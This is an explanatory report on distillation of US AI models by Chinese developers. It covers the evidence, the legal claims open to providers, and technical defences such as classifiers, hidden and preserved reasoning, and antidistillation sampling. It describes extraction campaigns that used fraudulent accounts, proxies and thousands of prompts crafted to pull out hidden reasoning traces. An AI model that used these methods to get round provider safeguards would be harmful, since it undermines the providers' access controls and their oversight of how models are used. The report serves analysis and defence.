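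A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a team pays once for an American model's answer to a hard question and can then train its own models on that answer repeatedly. This is especially useful to developers short of computing power.

Chinese military researchers have also trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

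In policy documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation but does not tell companies to copy American models. In January 2026, for example, eight agencies issued a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports model training, fine-tuning and distillation. A factory could follow that advice by distilling a large Chinese model into a small one.

These documents are more reliable than an accuser's description because the people who did the work wrote many of them. However, researchers choose what to publish, and a company has little reason to describe the training data for its best commercial model. The review is good evidence that the practice is routine, but it provides much less evidence about the models at the centre of the dispute.

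### How China and the companies have replied

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations and defended distillation as a technique. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said the charges lacked evidence and described distillation as common practice. China also said its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

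Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. US Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique but was open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. The regulators made no concrete commitments.

An embassy spokesman called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since a company facing possible sanctions has reason to say little whether or not the charge is true.

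China is right that distillation is common. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that companies and open-source groups often distil other developers' systems in legitimate work. American academics have also openly trained models on the outputs of commercial ones. Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to build Alpaca, and the s1 team used Google's Gemini. Rawat and colleagues found very weak and highly uncertain evidence that a US company's model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, learned from Chinese rivals.

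None of this answers the accusation about fraudulent accounts. The US agencies call distillation "legitimate and useful" but object to the deception and the scale of the copying. In their public replies, Chinese officials mostly defend the technique and deny the rest in general terms.

### How central was distillation?

The three US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the effort a company puts into collecting data doesn't show how much the data improved its models. Only the developers could measure that, by training the same model with and without the distilled text.

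People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side's explanation suits its own interests.

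The timing of China's progress does little to support the "main reason" claim. SCSP tracks the gap between the best US and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. It estimates from a chart that the gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. China had therefore nearly caught up soon after the agencies' earliest date for the campaigns, and it fell further behind during the year they say the campaigns spread. Distillation may still have kept the gap from growing faster, and Chinese developers may have used American outputs before late 2024. SCSP cautions that such convergence does not show what caused it.

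The public evidence suggests that distillation played a limited role in the original R1. The agencies' list includes no teacher that could have supplied R1's reasoning traces, because none of the GPT-4 models available before R1's release was a reasoning model. R1-Zero also came close to R1's score on AIME 2024 without any example traces, so copied traces are unlikely to be the source of most of R1's mathematical skill. Distilled text could still have improved R1's writing and general answers, or reached its base model through the web.

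Fable 5 can't have been the main source of Kimi K3's general ability either. Pretraining a large model takes months, and Fable had been out for only five weeks when K3 was released. Fable's outputs could have improved K3's coding and agentic work near the end of training, and Moonshot may have used older Claude models before that. SCSP lists K3 at 158 on the Epoch index and Fable at 163, but two models can have similar scores without one being trained on the other's outputs.

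Distillation may have mattered more for MiniMax's agentic coding. Anthropic says it watched that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that it matched the campaign's timing to the company's product plans. The 13 million exchanges focused on coding and tool use, which developers teach mainly in post-training. If Anthropic's account is accurate, MiniMax treated Claude as a major source of data for those skills. Its model could still have learned most of them from other data.

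## What do terms of service forbid, and can they be enforced?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. A provider can close the account of anyone who does so, but its chances in court are uncertain. As of early December 2026, no provider was known to have sued over output distillation, and no court had ruled on it. A provider's legal position is strongest against people who lie to get an account or come back after a ban, and weakest against a developer who only bought the outputs.

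### What the contracts say

The providers give customers ownership of the output but restrict what they can do with it. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals, let users own what the model writes but forbid them to use it to develop "models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's business agreement has the same two provisions. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, which tracks changes to the contract, shows the ownership clause still in force in August 2026.

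Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train competing models. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* compares such clauses for eight models, including Google's Gemini (Henderson and Lemley, 2024). The essay *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* reports that xAI has a similar ban.

| Contract | Who owns the output | What the customer may not do | Exceptions |
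|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals (January 2026) | The user | Develop competing models with it, or extract it automatically | None stated |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | The customer | Develop AI models with it that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Some in-house classifiers, and fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service |
| Anthropic, businesses | The customer, if it complies with the terms | Build a competing product, train competing models, resell access, or help others do so | Anthropic's express approval |
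| Google, Gemini API (May 2024) | Google does not claim it | Develop models that compete with the service, or try to replicate the underlying model | None stated |

Some contracts go further. In 2024, Microsoft barred Copilot customers from using outputs to improve any other AI service, even one that didn't compete with Microsoft.

OpenAI's business agreement defines dozens of terms, but not "compete." Because OpenAI sells general-purpose models, almost any language model could arguably be a competitor. Under the agreement's exceptions, a hospital may use GPT's answers to train a model that sorts letters by department, as long as it keeps the model in-house. If the hospital sells the model, it loses the exception, but it breaks the contract only if the model competes with OpenAI. The contract doesn't settle whether a university's free chatbot competes.

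### Open-weight licences

The licences of open-weight models vary more. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which places almost no limits on use, and expressly allows developers to distil the model. Meta's licence for Llama 2 barred users from improving any other large language model with Llama 2's outputs. Meta lifted that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but required the names of derivative models to start with "Llama". Stability AI similarly barred users from improving other foundational generative models with the outputs of its image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

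Bans in the licences of downloadable models are hard to enforce because anyone can run a downloaded model without an account, so the developer can't cut off access. Licences also usually depend on copyright. Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights may be purely functional, like a procedure, in which case copyright wouldn't protect them. The licence would then be at most a contract with whoever accepted it.

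### A developer that buys from a reseller

Suppose a reseller opens 200 accounts with an American provider and accepts its terms. Over a year, it pays the provider $60,000 for a million answers to programming questions and sells the answers to a developer for $100,000. The developer, which has never had an account with the provider, trains a rival coding model on them. The provider could try five kinds of legal claim.

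### Breach of contract

The provider has a good claim against the reseller. Anthropic's terms, as ConductAtlas reproduces them, forbid unapproved resale and helping anyone else train a competing model. OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers from buying or selling API keys, the codes that identify a paying account.

But the developer never agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley point out that terms of service bind only the people who deal with the provider. They don't "run with" a model's output the way some restrictions on land bind every later owner. The provider would have a stronger case if it could show that the reseller was acting for the developer, or that the developer's own staff opened the accounts. Anthropic's claim to have traced accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek could therefore matter in court.

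The provider would struggle to prove its losses even against the reseller, because it received its normal price for every answer. It could lose future customers to the rival model, but it would have to show how much the answers improved that model. OpenAI's business agreement allows claims for indirect losses when a customer breaks the restrictions, but caps the total at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, which here is $60,000. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and a planned resale for training probably counts as wilful.

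A provider also has to prove who broke the contract, with what intent, and what measurable harm it caused. This is difficult when distillers use proxies and many accounts, according to Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*.

A court order might be more useful than damages. OpenAI's contracts require private arbitration for most disputes but let the company ask a court to stop unauthorised use. Such an order could end the reseller's sales, but the developer would still have the model it had trained.

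In the United States, copyright preemption may also block the provider's claim. Under this rule, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that amount to copyright under another name. If nobody owns a copyright in the output, a court could see a clause that forbids copying it into a training set as an attempt to create a private copyright. Some courts refuse to enforce such clauses and others enforce them, so the outcome may depend on where the provider sues. Henderson and Lemley add that courts could reject clauses against competition under antitrust law or as a misuse of intellectual property.

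### Copyright

Copyright is a weak basis for a claim against distillation because US law protects only works with a human author. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt generally isn't enough of a human contribution, according to Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*. Even if a model's answer did qualify for copyright, the provider has usually assigned its rights in the answer to the customer.

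Anthropic's contract may offer a way around the second problem. In the text that ConductAtlas records, the contract assigns Anthropic's rights in the output to the customer "subject to" the customer's compliance with the terms, so a reseller that breaks them may never receive those rights. But this gives Anthropic no copyright claim if the output has no copyright.

The provider can't rely on copyright in the model itself either. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that distillation doesn't copy a model's software code, the part that copyright could most plausibly protect.

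A recent ruling on a similar dispute shows what the provider lacks. On 29 September 2026, a US appeals court decided that ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by training a legal search engine on its material. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS. The contractor's drafters based many of the memos' questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw service. The lower court had found that the memos copied 2,243 headnotes.

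ROSS argued fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The court rejected this defense because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. On appeal, ROSS did not dispute that it was responsible for its contractor's copying.

Like ROSS, our developer wanted to compete with the provider and got its training data through a middleman. The crucial difference is that people wrote the headnotes. If a court found copyright in a model's answers, and the provider still owned it, the ROSS ruling would make a rival's fair-use defence harder.

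Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies copyright protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning almost immediately in cases that do.

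### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (2026) that model weights and training methods easily qualify. That is much harder to argue for a model's answers, because the provider sells them to anyone with an account. OpenAI also assigns its customers "all" its rights in the output, which seems to include any trade secret in the text itself.

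The developer could also say it was reverse engineering, or studying a product to learn how it works. US trade secret law treats this as a proper way to obtain information. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) argues that the law has never required reverse engineering to be difficult or expensive, and that trade secret law is an obstacle only when the work breaks some other law.

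*When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* takes the opposite view. It argues that the legal protection for reverse engineering covers people who own a product outright, whereas API customers have only a conditional right to use the outputs. Fake accounts, shared credentials and routers that hide the source of a request would then count as "improper means" of obtaining a secret. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking the terms of service would also count.

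Both sides discuss *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a 2020 appeals court decision about a public website that gave life insurance quotes. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. No single quote was secret, but the court held that taking so many by machine could be improper, because no one could have collected that many by hand. Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj disagrees, because Compulife's quotes came from a proprietary database and the case also involved allegations of copied software code.

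Sokhansanj has the better argument. The defendants in *Compulife* were reconstructing part of an existing database that its owner kept private. A language model writes new answers on request, so even a million of them are not a copy of a hidden collection. Proving improper means also doesn't help the provider unless the distiller obtained a secret. A hidden reasoning trace might be one, but Sokhansanj sees no evidence that distillers are getting full traces. Anthropic has reported requests for reconstructed traces, which may differ from the originals.

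If a court did find a trade secret, the developer could also be liable, because US law covers anyone who "knew or had reason to know" that others had obtained the secret improperly. A buyer might have reason to know this if a rival's reasoning was being sold in bulk. The developer could reply that it used the answers only to test its own model. Tishler notes that such testing can look much like distillation to an outsider.

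Sokhansanj mentions one lawsuit that accused a company of taking trade secrets by jailbreaking a model. The parties settled before the court considered the merits.

In Europe, trade secret law also allows some reverse engineering of lawfully acquired products unless a contract restricts it. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, sees no obvious reason to treat querying a public AI service differently. This exception would help the reseller less, because it accepted a contract that forbids reverse engineering.

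### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the act covers people who obtain information they may not access at all, but not people who use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. A reseller that opens accounts under its own name and breaks the no-resale rule has therefore probably not violated the act.

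The case against the reseller is stronger if it comes back under false names after the provider closes its accounts. Sokhansanj compares this to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld CFAA convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public state website to extract protected records. The comparison isn't exact, because a reseller that invents a customer and pays for new access hasn't taken anybody's records. Variant's *License to Distill* draws a similar line to Sokhansanj's, calling distillers "unauthorized" when a laboratory has explicitly banned them or revoked their access.

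The developer itself never accessed the provider's computers. To hold it responsible, the provider or a prosecutor would have to show that it directed the evasion or conspired in it. An order for a million answers wouldn't prove that, but messages in which the developer told the reseller how to replace blocked accounts might.

Writing in 2024, before Anthropic's accusations, Henderson and Lemley were more sceptical that either the CFAA or the US law against bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works would help model developers much. Sokhansanj's view is more persuasive when a user keeps returning after a ban, but neither view helps a provider whose customer has only broken its terms.

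### Unfair competition and interference

A provider could also argue that the developer competed unfairly by using work it didn't pay to create. Preemption is again a problem, because a complaint about copying unprotected text is close to a copyright claim. The Lanham Act, the federal law on unfair competition, mainly covers misleading customers. It might apply if the developer sold its model as Claude, but not if it only trained the model on Claude's answers.

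Tortious interference is probably a better claim against the developer. The provider would have to show that the developer knew about the resale ban and induced the reseller to break it, but the developer needn't have signed a contract itself. Thomson Reuters made this claim against ROSS, but the appeal concerned only copyright. The claim could also be preempted, and it would fail if a court found the resale ban unenforceable.

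Companies often combine these claims. In *Fastcase v. Alexi*, a legal-data company sued a customer that had used its licensed data for a generative AI product. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* reports that Fastcase alleged breach of contract, theft of trade secrets and violations of the Lanham Act. Alexi replied that the licence was never meant to prevent such use. Fastcase had a direct contract with the company it sued, but our provider has no such contract with the developer.

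### Is there a double standard?

Critics say AI companies want to stop others from doing what they did themselves. The companies trained on books, websites and songs, often without permission, and argued that this was fair use. In a 2023 submission to the US Copyright Office, quoted by Computer Weekly, Anthropic described training as an analysis of statistical relationships between words and concepts. A distiller could describe training on Claude's answers the same way. Jenkins notes that Anthropic's complaints closely resemble those of the writers and artists whose work was used to train such models.

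The disputes over that earlier training continue. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and AI Law Wiki's *News April 06 2026* (2026) lists the instalments. In August 2026, music publishers belonging to Sony and Warner accused the company of "blatant theft", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property*.

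American companies have also distilled one another's models. In court in 2026, Elon Musk said that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models and that it was standard practice to use other companies' AI to validate one's own. Henderson and Lemley cite an earlier report that a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained on text generated by GPT-4. Google denied training its Bard chatbot on ChatGPT's data.

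The companies reply, as the US agencies do, that they object to lying and evading bans, not to distillation itself. A company can consistently argue that learning from text is fair but lying to obtain it isn't. The judge in the pirated-books case drew a similar distinction in 2025, ruling that training on the books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

This reply justifies action against fake accounts, but not everything the contracts forbid. A start-up that gives its real name, pays full price and openly trains a competing model on the answers deceives nobody, but the terms still forbid it. To defend that ban, a provider has to argue that it deserves to control what others learn from its outputs, which is very close to the argument authors make against AI companies. The providers' case is stronger in one respect, because their customers accepted the restriction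 before receiving the text, while many authors never had a chance to set terms for AI training.

Sokhansanj would resolve this by pursuing the fraud without creating new property rights in model outputs. Such rights could let frontier laboratories learn from everyone else's work while preventing others from learning from theirs.

### Effects on researchers and start-ups

Honest users bear much of the burden of these clauses. Researchers use strong models to label data, filter text and write training examples, and many public datasets contain answers from GPT-4. Henderson and Lemley argue that the restrictions "chill good faith research". For example, the Stanford team behind Alpaca limited the model to academic use and cited OpenAI's ban on competing models as one reason.

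The clauses haven't stopped people from training models on proprietary outputs. Henderson and Lemley described many datasets and models built on such outputs, and found that companies had done little more than suspend some accounts. Nobody seems to have counted the projects that researchers have abandoned or kept private because of the terms. A university with cautious lawyers may avoid work that an anonymous group publishes freely, even if a provider would never sue either.

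A start-up has more to lose. Its product may depend on a provider that can close its account without going to court, and investors may ask where its training data came from. It also can't always know how an open-weight model was trained. Tishler considers a company that builds on such a model and later learns that the model's developer distilled it in breach of a provider's terms. It is unclear whether that company would be liable, so Tishler advises checking where third-party models come from.

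The same contracts also restrict developers who aren't distilling anything. In early 2026, Anthropic stopped customers from using its cheaper subscriptions with outside programming tools such as OpenCode, so they had to pay API prices or use Anthropic's own Claude Code. Jenkins warns that such rules make it harder to work with several companies' models at once, and says competition authorities should scrutinize them if the provider has significant market power.

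Economists have begun to study distillation as a form of competition. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a market in which a newcomer distils an established company's AI model, and finds conditions under which the company can drive the newcomer out of the market. That would protect the company's investment in its model but leave customers with one fewer supplier.

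Legal scholars disagree about how much to limit such clauses. Henderson and Lemley want legislators, not companies, to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable, though they accept that weak contracts leave developers with fewer ways to stop harmful uses. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Penalties would help where voiding alone doesn't, because a researcher who can't afford a lawyer may obey a clause that no court would uphold.

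## Can providers prevent distillation by technical means?

Providers can make distillation slower and more expensive, but no known technical defence stops it completely. They can restrict who gets access, show less of the model's reasoning, or alter the text so that a student model learns less from it. All three are limited because an answer that helps a customer can also help train a student model. Some also make the product worse for honest users.

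### Controlling who gets access

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran. When an account seems to operate from one of these countries or to resell access, the company can demand proof of identity and ban the account if its owner provides none, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). A distiller who looks like an ordinary foreign customer may never face this check. Proxy services also use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and those companies would pass the check.

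Banning accounts one at a time doesn't achieve much either. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The company now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts so it can act against all of the accounts at once.

Providers also use classifiers, programs that sort traffic into normal and suspicious. Anthropic blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign. The US agencies' September advisory suggests other signs to look for, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and groups of accounts that behave alike.

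Honest customers can trigger the same signals. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a classifier flags 90% of those accounts and 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers, so about eleven in twelve flagged accounts would be honest. A provider therefore needs more evidence before banning an account.

Providers can look for distillation by examining many related requests together, which should give fewer false alarms than judging each one alone. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) call this a batch-level defence in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. They think current versions probably detect distillation campaigns only after the fact. They also think a real-time version would be very important but hard to build, because distillers spread their requests over many accounts and locations.

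The advisory recommends giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, since they could switch to another account if they knew. The provider might reduce the depth of the model's reasoning or vary its style. The agencies say that some Chinese developers already check replies for tampering, so the worse answers may not fool them for long.

No single provider can see all of a campaign that draws on several companies' models. The advisory therefore asks model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to share signs of distillation, such as linked accounts. According to CyberScoop, the advisory also calls for allied countries to take part. SecureWorld points out that competing laboratories have no established way to share this information, and that the advisory doesn't say who should organise the sharing or what legal protection the laboratories would need, for instance under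 antitrust law.

### Hiding the reasoning

Most of the gain from distilling mathematical skill comes from the teacher's reasoning, so providers have a good reason to hide that reasoning or show only a summary. Anthropic's API also returns the full reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block" that the customer can't read. The customer's software sends the block back with the next message so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.

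This protection is imperfect. In August 2026, researchers showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, as Willison (2026) reports in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. Anthropic also describes a laboratory that tried more than 12,000 different requests for Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory then ran a larger campaign with the few that worked.

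Hiding a model's reasoning also doesn't stop a developer from using the model to write tasks or grade answers. Anthropic says that Z.AI, which it calls Zhipu, used Claude to judge other models' outputs and to score and filter training data.

### Preserved thinking

In Anthropic's newest defence of this kind, the API checks that each thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. *Preserved thinking* explains that distillers often alter the earlier part of a conversation to get at the reasoning.

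Anthropic introduced the rule in stages, starting with new accounts, where it sees the most abuse. On some models, it has also made thinking blocks readable only by the account that created them and accounts linked to it. This makes it harder for a distiller to continue with collected transcripts after a ban.

| Claude models | API accounts covered by preserved thinking | Thinking blocks tied to one account? |
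|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Those created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Those created since 31 August 2026 | No |

The rule also covers customers who reach these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. People who use Claude.ai, Claude Code or Claude Cowork don't have to change anything.

Many developers edit conversations for ordinary reasons. An agent that works for hours may run out of room for text, so its software replaces older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. Other programs insert reminders for the model or change its tools partway through a task. Anthropic offers its own versions of compaction and tool changes that don't break the rule, both still in beta. Developers can also let the API drop the affected thinking blocks, but Claude continues without its earlier reasoning and may produce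 significantly more tokens, which the customer pays for.

### Antidistillation sampling

A provider that wants to show full reasoning traces can try to make them poor training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher picks each token, favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability but which would harm the performance of a student trained on them.

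The provider doesn't know which model the distiller will train, so it uses a stand-in, called a proxy. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its loss on a test of the skill the provider wants to protect. After some text c, the harm from training on token a is the change in that loss after one training step of size η:

Δ(a) = ℓ(θ + η∇ log p(a | c; θ)) − ℓ(θ)

Here p is the proxy's probability. With q(a) as the teacher's probability and τ as the usual sampling temperature, the teacher then picks token a with a probability proportional to

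exp[log q(a)/τ + λΔ(a)]

The provider chooses λ. At zero, the teacher writes normally, and higher values do more damage to the student.

In the earlier weather example, the teacher gives "sunny", "cloudy" and "wet" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose that training on "cloudy" would harm the proxy, with λΔ = 0.5, and that the other two words would make no difference. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities become about 0.62, 0.29 and 0.09. The teacher still usually writes "sunny", but small changes like these can accumulate over thousands of tokens.

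Computing Δ directly would take a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. They compute g = ∇ℓ(θ), the direction in which the proxy gets worse fastest, and keep a second copy of the proxy moved slightly that way. Up to a constant that λ can absorb, the harm from each token is then roughly

[log p(a | c; θ + εg) − log p(a | c; θ)] / ε

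where ε is a small number. Tokens that the worsened copy finds more likely than the original does are the ones to favour. The provider only has to run both copies of the proxy for each new token, though this still adds to the cost of every answer.

In the experiments, the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, the proxy was a Qwen model and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The teacher still solved about 70% of problems, but training on its traces left the student worse than not training on them at all. Raising the temperature, which makes all of the teacher's choices more random, cut the teacher's accuracy to 20% when it was raised enough to harm the student as much. The result also shows that the method can work when the proxy and the student come from different model families.

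But accuracy measures only the final answer. In one sample trace from a setting where it scored 70.8%, the teacher repeated the word "fiber", said it wasn't designed to help with sales calculations, and then solved the problem correctly. At 82%, the sample trace was readable apart from an odd phrase or two. A customer who reads the reasoning would be unlikely to accept the first trace, and a distiller could easily filter it out.

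### Less visible changes to the text

Later methods try to keep reasoning traces readable to people. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a method that rewrites the trace after the teacher has produced its answer, so the answer can't be affected. It reports that this hinders distillation into student models of up to 32 billion parameters.

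In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) delete a few sentences from the finished trace. They choose sentences that the model's attention keeps returning to later in its reasoning. They first delete those in which the model plans, expresses doubt or checks itself, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". These shape the reasoning but contain few facts or calculations, so a reader can usually follow the trace without them. Four small models trained as students learned less from the shortened traces.

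*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) leaves the teacher's weights unchanged and adds a small trained network that adjusts the score of each possible next token. Training pushes the adjusted scores towards choices that should confuse a proxy student, while keeping them close to the teacher's normal scores. The provider needs the proxy only during this training, so producing answers takes little extra computation. A single setting controls the strength of the defence, and setting it to zero restores the original teacher.

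Hartman and colleagues describe another method, LADS, which targets distillers who use many accounts. When different accounts send similar prompts, LADS links the random choices used to generate the answers. Each user sees a normal answer, but a distiller who combines the accounts should get less varied data.

### Do these defences survive further training?

Researchers usually test a defence right after distillation, but a serious developer would probably continue with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling before and after reinforcement learning, using a Qwen student with 0.5 billion parameters and a teacher with 1.5 billion. They applied the defence at three strengths, which cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%.

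The altered traces made the students worse at first, but after reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings almost caught up with a student trained on normal traces. They also did better than a model trained only with reinforcement learning, so even the altered traces helped. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but at that setting the teacher was nearly useless too. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10% loss in the teacher's performance would deter most providers.

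A likely explanation is that the student doesn't need perfect examples. If altered traces still show the student roughly how to approach a hard problem, reinforcement learning can then make its solutions more reliable.

Javaheri and colleagues trained students on material based on the reasoning summaries that commercial models return. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as students trained on the full traces. This weakens the case for summaries as a defence too, although they still make distillers do extra work.

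All of these experiments used small models and mathematics problems. Javaheri and colleagues also didn't test the methods that delete sentences or train the defence into the teacher. Those defences might last longer, but their developers should also test them after reinforcement learning.

### Useful answers are useful training data

A mathematician may ask a model for a complete proof, and a distiller may ask for the same proof to train a student model. Leaving out steps would make the answer less useful to both. Providers can accept this trade-off in a few dangerous fields, where most customers don't need full answers, but not in programming or mathematics, which make up much of what they sell.

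A distiller doesn't have to send the requests itself. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which had been recorded and sold by the outside apps or routing services those people used. Their questions were real, so a classifier that looks for extraction would find little. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop but that purchases like this are much harder to prevent.

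Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and keeping the replies for training. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Anthropic could at least look for these accounts, but it can do nothing about a transcript that somebody has already sold.

### Have the defences slowed anyone down?

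The best evidence that providers have prevented distillation by technical means is a delay at Z.AI. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but had not done so by 26 November. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and expected new US limits on computing power to delay the release further, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This account comes from a single anonymous source, and large models often run late for other reasons.

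As a second example, Anthropic says that Z.AI tried to distil Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the model's safeguards in that field. Z.AI's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, specifically because they thought those were less well protected. The safeguards protected Fable but may only have shifted the distillation attempts to other models.

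The overall volume of exchanges gives no sign that the earlier defences worked. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, compared with the total of about 150,000 it reported for DeepSeek in February. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the figures are too early to show whether preserved thinking works.

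Safeguards would matter less if, as some believe, the leading Chinese laboratories no longer depend on distillation. Z.AI's latest model, GLM-5.4, offers some support for this view. Released on 23 November, it extends an earlier 750-billion-parameter model, and Z.AI says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. But the company hasn't shown that it trained GLM-5.4 without outputs from American models. If Anthropic's counts are right, several laboratories were still using thousands of fake accounts in July to get Claude's outputs, though they may have found the data useful without needing it.

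### What the defences cost everyone else

These defenses can also harm paying customers. Anthropic charges for all of Claude's reasoning tokens, including those it doesn't show. If a customer's agent makes an expensive mistake, the customer has paid for reasoning that might explain the mistake but can't read it. Customers would find it even harder to notice if a provider secretly worsened its answers. SecureWorld notes that honest heavy users may wonder whether this is happening to them, now that the advisory has made the tactic public.

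Some of the changes also help customers. Javaheri and colleagues note that summaries can prevent passwords and other secrets in a trace from leaking. Anthropic says that leaving earlier messages unchanged lets its API reuse more of its previous work, which makes requests faster and cheaper.

Outside researchers who study how models reason lose more. A summary can leave out important steps or add things the model never wrote, so it is weak evidence of how the model reached an answer. Preserved thinking also prevents researchers from testing how much an earlier message mattered by changing it while keeping the model's later reasoning. Deleting sentences would be worse for safety research, because a model's doubts and corrections are often what researchers most want to read.

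The advisory says providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's answers. To do that, a provider has to know who these people are, and a graduate student who sends thousands of similar reasoning problems from an ordinary account looks a lot like a distiller. Providers could give approved researchers full access, but they would then be choosing who gets to study their models.

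## How have governments responded?

The US government has accused Chinese developers of distillation and threatened them with sanctions, but as of early December 2026 was not known to have penalised any company. The White House's main policy on distillation assigns tasks only to federal agencies. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would go further, passed a House committee in April but apparently had not become law. China rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures. No other government appears to have adopted a comparable policy.

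### What Washington has done

| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it does | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memo NSTM-4 | 23 April | Promises information and help for US companies, and considers penalties | Federal agencies |
| State Department instructions | 24 April | Have diplomats warn other governments about three Chinese developers | US diplomats |
| Treasury's threat | July | Raises the possibility of sanctions and Entity List designation | Nobody |
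| Joint advisory | September | Names six developers and recommends defences | Nobody |
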